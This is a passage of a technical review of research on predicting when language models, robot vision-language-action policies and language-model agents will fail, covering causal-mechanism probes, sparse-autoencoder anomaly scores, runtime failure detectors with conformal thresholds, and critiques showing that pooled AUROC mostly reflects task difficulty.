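*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether a single, much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, will answer a particular input correctly. It uses five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the model's mechanism. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Under the proposed mechanism, the model determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copies the name in that position.

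The researchers first located this position variable by searching for a part of the model's activations that, when swapped between two runs, changes the answer as the mechanism implies. For example, moving that part from a run on a sentence whose answer is the second name into the run on the sentence above should change the answer from "Anna" to "Tom". They then used the variable in two ways.

Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed the variable properly for a new input x. The researchers take the relevant part of the activations from x and insert it into runs on k familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. In its simplest form the score is

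score(x) = (1/k) × Σ mᵢ(x)

where mᵢ(x) is 1 if run i then gives the output that the mechanism implies, and 0 if it does not. If the answer to x is the second name, each familiar run should now produce its own second name. If unusual wording in x has disrupted the computation, the inserted activations will not work reliably and the score will be low.

Value probing takes less compute because it does not need the extra runs. The researchers train a classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value (here "first" or "second") from the same part of the activations. The score for a new input is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be scarce.

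The figures below are AUROCs for the name task and for a task of judging whether a price lies between two bounds. The shifted inputs use names from another language in the name task and a different currency format in the price task.

| Method | Names, familiar | Names, shifted | Prices, familiar | Prices, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.856 |
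| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Correctness probe on the prompt's last token | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Output probability | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.631 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts that Huang and colleagues tried, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. The correctness probe was the best of these four on familiar prices but close to useless after the currency changed. Probes that monitor an agent's run could have the same weakness.

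Counterfactual simulation predicted less well where researchers knew little about the mechanism. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's output probability was a slightly better predictor (0.810 against 0.785). Output probability was also better when the researchers lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task (0.931 against 0.860). Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new input, so it can flag a particular answer but cannot identify in advance the kinds of input on which the model will fail.

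### Does a useful predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most robust predictors, while Li and colleagues found predictive heads that work against the predicted behaviour. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a head can show which rule a model has learned without helping to apply it. Huang and colleagues compared one model's responses to many inputs. For that comparison, a feature is useful if it goes wrong when the answer does, and features that help produce the answer are more likely to do so.

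Even within one model, representations that strongly affect the output can be weak predictors of errors. Huang and colleagues found such representations in early layers and suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

Causal evidence is more practical for a developer with a single model. Researchers needed a population of trained models to learn that a certain kind of head goes with a certain rule, but an analyst can intervene on just one model. But the developer would still need a good account of the mechanism, and few accounts of what agents do are as complete as the one for the name task.

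### Narrow angles between concepts

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, come closer to describing a failure region in advance. A language model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. When two concepts with similar directions are active together, they can interfere with each other, and Lu and colleagues predict that the model will then often fail to combine them. For a set S of directions a₁, a₂ and so on, they define compositional interference as

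CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For two directions at right angles, CI is 0. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and for parallel directions it is 0.5.

They first tested the idea on small transformers trained to follow artificial commands such as "jump twice", and found that higher interference was associated with more errors. They then tested larger models on two-step questions. To predict whether a model would correctly answer "birth year of the author of 1984", they measured its activations for "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately, using only cases where it answered both parts correctly. When they grouped the questions by CI, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell as CI rose (a correlation of −0.855). Grouping averages out much of the noise, so individual questions are less predictable than this figure suggests.

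The method also worked on facts in other languages. Lu and colleagues compared the activations for an English question with directions typical of text in another language, such as Spanish, without translating the question. In every language tested, CI predicted Llama's errors better than the overall error rate did. It failed for Chinese with Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model stores many facts directly in Chinese.

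These forecasts describe inputs that testers can try, such as "questions about notable deaths, asked in Russian". Making them requires a list of concepts and inputs that isolate each one. To write the second part of a two-step question, the analyst also has to know, for example, that Orwell wrote *1984*. The researchers used a tenth of their data to choose which layer to read, so the method needs some test results first. It predicts only failures to combine concepts that the model handles well separately, and only when those concepts are on the list.

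### Comparing image classifiers

In image classifiers, the geometry of a network's representations of familiar classes can indicate how useful its features will be for new ones. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ten classes of images. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise new classes. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes could differ greatly on the new ones.

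Each class forms a cloud of points in the network's last hidden layer. The researchers measured the clouds' effective dimension D, their radius R and their utility Ψ, which is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than it needs to. These quantities determine how many randomly chosen dimensions are enough to separate P classes at least half the time:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + R⁻²))

A smaller D makes familiar classes easier to separate, but low D and low Ψ both predicted poor results on new classes. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation, in which the network keeps only the few features it needs for the classes it was trained on.

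They then applied the two markers to publicly available networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on the original images. The markers favoured one set for 14 networks, and that set did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across nine new datasets. Choosing the more accurate weights was right only 37% of the time. However, the markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 networks, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same comparisons (67%). The markers showed that the older weights were generally better on new datasets, which accuracy on the original images would not have suggested, but they added little beyond that.

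How well the markers predict also depends on the type of shift. When the researchers kept the same classes and corrupted the images with noise or blur, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. An analyst therefore has to know roughly how the inputs will change. The analyst also needs at least two networks to compare, because no particular value of D or Ψ shows that a network is unsafe.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) ranks models by their circuits instead. A model scores high when it uses similar circuits for the same class in different styles of image, such as photographs and sketches, and different circuits for different classes. Across 48 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy under shift, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations. The paper also proves that the score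 will recover the true ranking as the number of sampled image domains grows. But the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy under shift have higher scores, which the paper supports only with experiments.

A simpler predictor can sometimes match a rank correlation of 0.88. *Inside-Out*, a study of vision transformers, used the same benchmark with a different collection of models. Averaged over 12 shifts between image styles, accuracy on familiar images alone had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy under shift, compared with 0.90 for one of the paper's internal measures. The internal measure had a clearer advantage in predicting the size of the differences in accuracy, explaining 86% of the variance on average compared with 77%.

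*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) reports a similar result for robot policies, which coped better with unfamiliar scenes when the attention of their vision transformers picked out objects more accurately. This result also helps rank models, but it does not identify the scenes in which a given robot will fail.

### Counting active features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to detect unfamiliar inputs without deciding in advance what might be unusual about them. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, and trained autoencoders on its activations for the same stories. They then added typing errors to new stories. When every word contained an error, nearly 30% more features were active in one layer than with clean text.

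They found a similar rise in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in exam questions contained typing errors. But the typing errors caused both changes, so this does not establish that the feature count can be used to predict which questions the model will get wrong. A model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones.

To score individual inputs, Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of unfamiliarity:

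F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and s is the median reconstruction error in training. The strength of feature i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which that feature is active. A feature active in 1% of examples gets a weight of about 4.6, while one active in half of them gets zero. The score therefore rises when the autoencoder reconstructs an activation badly or represents it with rare features.

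In the small model, the average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words contained errors. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so a threshold would either miss many altered stories or flag many clean ones. The method needs an autoencoder that reconstructs the model's activations well, and it needs the input itself, so it could warn an operator about an unusual input only after the agent has encountered it.

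## Can a robot's internal signals warn that it is about to fail?

Even a warning that comes only after a robot has met an unusual situation can help, because the robot may have several seconds to stop before it drops or breaks something. Most recent work on such warnings concerns vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T, which are neural networks that control many general-purpose robot arms. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on demonstrations of robot tasks. At each decision, the model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup upright", and usually outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the model then plans a new one from fresh images. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed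 in up to 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones.

### From activations to a risk score

SAFE is a probe that reads a robot model's activations during a run. Gu and colleagues first ran the robot on a set of tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failed runs went wrong. At every step they took the activations from the model's last layer and combined them into one vector, e. A small network g turns each vector into a number, and a function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1. In the simpler version of SAFE, the score at step t is the running total:

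s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training raises the total score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. A second version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

Run length can make a detector look better than it is. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all LIBERO runs of a task to the same length before comparing scores.

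The simpler version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks used in training and 0.78 on held-out tasks across four combinations of robot model and simulator. In a test on a physical arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, its AUROC was 0.87 on training tasks but only 0.64 on held-out ones.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that limits false alarms. Suppose an operator accepts false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs and has 19 successful runs to calibrate with. The operator notes the highest score in each run and sorts the 19 scores. With n runs and a limit of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

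k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up = 20 × 0.9 = 18

This works because the score of a twentieth successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during a run.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while catching few failures. The guarantee also assumes that new runs are like the calibration runs. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the activations may be unusual even when the robot is doing well, so successful runs may score higher. A new successful run is then more likely to score in the top two places, and the false-alarm rate could be 30% instead of 10%. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested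 on held-out ones, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) partly blocked the robot's view in simulation, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, their probe identified the steps just before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. On runs where the camera shook instead, the AUROC was 0.689. The probe also gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run, so an operator would soon ignore it. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that, after a shift, detectors calibrated under the old conditions may also warn late or not at all.

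*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold intended to limit both false alarms and failures that happen without warning. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the paper's certified experiments, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier detectors. This is a large improvement, but an operator still could not rely on the limit.

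### Warning while the robot can still recover

A warning before the end of a run may still be too late. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore compared the timing of warnings with a point of no return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times in simulation, 50 times on each of ten LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of runs. They then restarted the robot from saved moments in those runs to estimate its chance of success from each one. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment from which that estimated chance stays at or below 10%.

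The predictor uses sparse-autoencoder features averaged over the last 40 steps. Before the point of no return, it separated future failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The table gives the results on held-out runs, which could last up to 520 steps.

| Alarm when predicted risk reaches | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
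|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At OpenVLA's success rate, about 48 of every 100 runs fail. The middle threshold would give a timely warning in about 26 of them and interrupt 13 of the 52 successful runs. That might be acceptable if a false alarm takes a few seconds of someone's time, but not if it stops a production line.

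Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features associated with failure. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. The feature was active when the robot stayed almost still near the object it was supposed to move. A vision-language model wrote descriptions of such features, and the researchers tested the descriptions by using them to predict when the features would be active in held-out clips. The predictions had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions were shuffled between features.

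However, a feature can correlate with failure only because it detects a difficult task. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that detected moka pots would seem to predict failure. The top runs for feature 480 came from four tasks, so this explanation is less likely for that feature, but still possible.

### Naming what went wrong

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a method that uses the same sparse-autoencoder features to detect a failure and to describe it, so an operator gets a description of the problem as well as a risk score. MIND starts with a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next". For simulated runs, the simulator records when each concept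 is true. A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the name must pass the same test on new runs.

This test shows that a feature accompanies an action, but not that the robot uses it to choose the action. To check that, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at 1.5 times its usual maximum throughout a simulated run and watched where the arm went. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Holding other features or random directions in the model's activations at a similar strength never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points for these concepts.

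With π0.5, steering had the opposite effect. Strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name still predicted what the arm would do on ordinary runs, but someone who used it to steer the robot would send the arm the wrong way. Li and colleagues' bracket models had a similar mismatch between heads that predicted a rule and heads that implemented it. Ahmed and colleagues tested steering only in simulation and only for action concepts, so names such as "bowl grasped" are supported only by correlation.

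During a run, MIND tracks how long each named feature has been on and how often it switches on and off. In its basic form, the alarm score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so its rise above the level of an average successful run splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one measurement, z̄ⱼ is its average in successful runs and wⱼ is its weight. MIND adds up the contributions for each concept and passes the largest to a language model, which writes a short note. For instance, if the feature for closing the gripper comes on while the one for being near the bowl stays off, the language model writes that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

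In simulation, MIND detected failures about as well as a monitor that used all the activations. Across 77 failed and 88 successful test runs of π0.5, MIND caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successes. The other monitor caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. But MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, so it usually didn't give advance warning.

Its results on a physical arm were much weaker. The main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on a task with a pot and lid and 0.60 on stacking cups, and both uncertainty ranges included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. On the pot task, the best of several versions caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which was about when the attempts went wrong. On the cup task, the best version caught all six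 failures on the second cup and none of the four on the first.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to how little of each failure they recorded. The operator stopped a failing arm after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed runs came after the failure began, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. If this is right, the high scores in simulation depend heavily on frames recorded after the failure began.

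The notes described the internal record fairly well but often gave the wrong type of failure. For OpenVLA, they named the right type in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. On the physical pot-and-lid task, they named the right type in 3 of 8 cases. An engineer could use the notes as leads, but not to judge which failures are most common.

### Learning from successful runs only

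SAFE and MIND both need examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a physical robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid this by training a linear probe to estimate how much of a task remains, using successful runs alone. If a successful run lasts T steps, the correct answer at step t is 1 − t/T. During a new run, they compare the probe's estimate with the amount that should remain at that point in a run of average length μ:

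score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested π0.5 on six simulated tasks, training the probe on 300 successful runs and testing it on 600 runs, half of them failures. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for SAFE, which was trained on an additional 300 failed runs. With false alarms limited to 5%, the probe caught 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. Part of this performance may reflect elapsed time, because t/μ keeps rising in any unfinished run. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the probe with a plain timer.

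Bhardwaj and colleagues tested six tasks on a physical arm, with 20 runs each. They measured whether scores were higher at steps after a failure than at other steps, which again rewards detecting a failure that has already happened. The paper gives an average AUROC of 0.78, although its six task results average 0.72. Pouring coffee beans had the lowest AUROC, at 0.26, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that a few spilled beans are hard to see and may barely change the activations. But when they left this task out of the training data, its AUROC was 0.84. A probe should not normally do so much better on a task it has never seen, so the results for single tasks are probably too noisy to rely on.

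### Are the robot's movements enough?

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to predicting failure from a robot's activations. It argues that activations mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour, so a probe learns what failure looks like in its training scenes and transfers poorly to other tasks. Its detector uses only the movements that the model outputs, so it can also be used with models whose internals are secret.

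ActProbe computes two numbers. One is the size of the commands in the current chunk, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. The other is how much the model has changed its mind. If each chunk covers H steps, the robot carries out s of them before replanning, and each action consists of D numbers, then the old and new plans overlap for H − s steps. The disagreement between them is

(1 / ((H − s) × D)) × Σ ‖old action − new action‖²

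where the sum runs over the overlapping steps. A small network with memory turns the two numbers into a probability of failure.

In four simulated settings, Huang, Li and colleagues compared the detectors after the first quarter of each run. SAFE's average AUROC fell from 0.77 on familiar tasks to 0.65 on held-out ones, while ActProbe's fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. This supports their claim about transfer, but other comparisons support it less.

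| Test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, held-out tasks | Alternative, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, simulation | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 (distance between activations) |
| Gu and colleagues, physical arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 (distance between activations) |
| Huang, Li and colleagues, simulation, first quarter of run | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 (ActProbe) |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, simulation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 (progress probe) |
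| Bhardwaj and colleagues, physical arm, step by step | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 (progress probe) |

The figures are AUROCs for SAFE's simpler version, and the last row averages the results for the six tasks. The rows use different robots, tasks and scoring rules, so only figures within a row are comparable. Still, the progress probe transferred well in both tests, which suggests that activation probes can transfer well and that this may depend on what they learn to predict. Remaining progress probably means much the same thing from task to task, whereas failure can look different. Neither paper tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether ActProbe would beat a progress probe.

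Besides movements, ActProbe's network receives the elapsed time and a numerical encoding of the written instruction. Without the instruction, it beat SAFE in three of five categories of simulated household task, though by only 0.002 in one of them, and lost clearly in the other two. Simpler checks on movements have done badly elsewhere. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, disagreement between actions had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

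Huang, Li and colleagues ran a small physical test of ActProbe, moving the detector from a simulated arm to a humanoid robot and trying two new picking tasks with 12 runs each. A result counted as correct if the detector stayed silent during a successful run or gave an alarm during a failed one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 runs and SAFE in 5, both fewer than the 12 or so expected from tossing a coin.

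### A failure region or only an alarm?

These signals mostly show that a robot has already got into trouble, not which situations will cause it to. Gu and colleagues report a "failure zone" where activations from failed runs on different tasks gather, but the zone doesn't define a set of situations that a tester could set up. For one model, it corresponded largely to the arm moving into strange positions out of the camera's view, which is a result of failing. On the physical robot, they found no clear zone.

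Detectors can be trained to pick up earlier signs of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues left out the part of each failed run after the failure began, reasoning that including it teaches a probe to recognise runs that have failed instead of runs that are about to fail. This improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulated tests, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when it could only be responding to the instruction and the starting scene. Some starting conditions must therefore have been recognisably risky, but the score does not show what they had in common.

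*VLA-Scope* (2026) adds some of that information. It first classifies how the initial input differs from familiar ones, with 91% accuracy, and then predicts whether the run will fail. The second step is needed because unfamiliarity alone is not enough to predict failure in robots either, as Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-FAIL*.

Tracing failures back to the training demonstrations comes closer to describing a region. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats this as a complement to monitoring during a run. The method, from *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), estimates how the robot's success rate would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. It estimates how much the demonstration contributed to each action in a set of test runs, then adds the contributions from successful runs and subtracts those from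 failed ones. Demonstrations with a low total are candidates for removal.

In one experiment, a physical robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The correct pull was horizontal if nothing lay on top of the book and vertical otherwise, but in the demonstrations horizontal pulls usually occurred in front of a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of 25 runs. The method identified the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and retraining on the filtered data raised the success rate to 84%. The failure region was a book with another on top, in front of a white background, and a tester could reproduce these conditions.

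In another experiment, the robot had learned to move a bin mainly by sliding it. When Agia and colleagues changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, every attempt failed, so a monitor that needed successful runs for comparison would have had none. The method traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and retraining on data with more examples of lifting raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

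In both cases the robot had to fail first, and the researchers had built the flaw into the demonstrations, so they knew what to look for. The method only ranks demonstrations, so someone still has to watch the most harmful ones, work out what they have in common and test the robot in new situations with the same features.

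## Can a language-model agent's internal signals warn that a run will fail?

A language-model agent works in rounds, each time taking an action, such as a web search or a shell command, and receiving the result. Failing runs can continue for a long time before they hit a limit, so spotting them early would save money and might prevent damage. As with robots, researchers have trained probes on the model's activations to predict failure. They disagree about how well these probes work, partly because a probe can score highly by recognising difficult tasks without detecting how the current run is going.

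### Probing an agent after its first action

The best early results come from Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it finds and buys a product that matches a request. They recorded 800 runs for each model in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four at each of 200 in WebShop. They took the activations at the end of the agent's action in each round and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the run would fail. They scored each run with a probe that had not seen its task in training.

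After one round of TextCraft, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. The signal took longer to appear in WebShop, where the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

Ruan and colleagues compared the probe with a predictor that used only token probabilities, text lengths and the number of earlier error messages. This predictor was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth, by which time more than a third of runs had finished. Adding its inputs to the probe did not improve the probe's predictions.

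### Stopping runs without losing too many successes

Ruan and colleagues used the probe's scores in a cascade of six gates, one after each of the first six rounds. Each gate stops the run if the run's score exceeds that round's threshold. Gates can wrongly stop runs that would have succeeded, and these errors can accumulate. If two gates each let through 98% of the runs that would have succeeded, together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

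The operator therefore sets a target for the whole cascade, such as letting 90% of would-be successes finish. The method tries 46,656 combinations of stricter and looser gates on a set of validation tasks. It keeps those that beat the target by at least two percentage points and picks the one that saves the most tokens. If no combination qualifies, it stops no runs. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on test tasks.

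| Environment and model | Best single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

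On average, the share of successful runs preserved stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target. In ALFWorld, a harder environment of simulated household tasks, the cascade saved only 10.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B at the 95% target and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

An operator who wants a guarantee needs a fresh set of successful runs to check the finished cascade. If the true survival rate is ρ, all n successful runs in that set will survive with probability ρⁿ. Even a perfect result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only a survival rate of

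ρ = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successful runs this is about 97.4%. Certifying 99% takes 299 successful runs, however good the probe is.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) question what such AUROCs measure. In their example, one agent attempted two coding tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It failed the easier task once and the harder task nine times. Without using any information from the run itself, a predictor could assign a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easier task and 0.9 to every attempt at the harder one.

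There are ten failures and ten successes, so the AUROC depends on 100 pairs, with half credit for ties.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| harder task | easier task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| harder task | harder task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| easier task | easier task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| easier task | harder task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC, which compares runs across all tasks, is 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task by the same model, is 0.50 because all those pairs are ties. The predictor's scores therefore reflect which task is harder and can't be used to tell which attempt at a task will fail.

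In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across other pairs

In the example w is 18%, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was at most 0.07%, so even perfectly separating failed from successful attempts at the same task would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.001. In one collection, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, as high as that of the best published failure predictors.

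The same arithmetic applies to Ruan and colleagues' experiment. With equal numbers of attempts at each of 100 tasks, at most 1% of the pairs of runs that AUROC compares can come from the same task. With 200 tasks, the limit is 0.5%. Their first-round AUROC of 0.86 therefore measures almost entirely how well the probe ranks runs of different tasks.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether activations also contain information about the particular run. They used runs recorded for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which had found that probes can predict the outcome of a code edit up to 25 steps ahead. In those runs, two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. They then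 compared successful and failed runs on the tasks where a model had both, 142 for Laguna and 174 for Qwen.

The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one Qwen configuration, at 0.551, differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests.

A simpler predictor used only the length of the run so far, measured by the number of tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns. On the Laguna runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best activation probe's at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was close to chance, at 0.502 to 0.503. A predictor could therefore get a good pooled score without any information about what the agent was doing beyond the run's length.

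The researchers also checked that the probes could detect a signal if there was one. The AUROC was 1.000 when they supplied a feature that encoded the outcome, and close to 0.5 with random noise or shuffled labels. From the activations, the probes could almost perfectly predict the length of the run and which code repository the agent was working on. With 142 tasks, the Laguna test would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but it could have missed a weaker signal, such as 0.53.

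In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found the same pattern in models that solve maths problems in a single answer. A probe on the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when attempts at the same problem were compared. A later analysis found a signal in 3 of 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without working the problem out. Some failing attempts are therefore recognisable from the start, but these are rare failures on problems the model usually solves.

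Monitors that read text have done no better early in coding runs. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs and trained a small language model to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens. The model did no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task (within-task AUROC 0.50), even though by that point 88% of runs in the main collection had executed tests and a third had edited code.

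### When agents change course

Early signals fail partly because the agent may later abandon what it is doing. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions and state their confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. The models ranged from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and the questions often took dozens of searches. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the words it wrote, but did not probe its activations.

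At the last step, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help. These AUROCs were pooled across questions, so the low early values mean that early confidence was a poor guide even to which questions were hard.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, and finally combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches. These early figures applied to searches it was about to abandon, and its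 confidence rose to 85% when it found the right man.

A search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found that the agent switched approach in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, and did so an average of 8.5 times per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more evidence.

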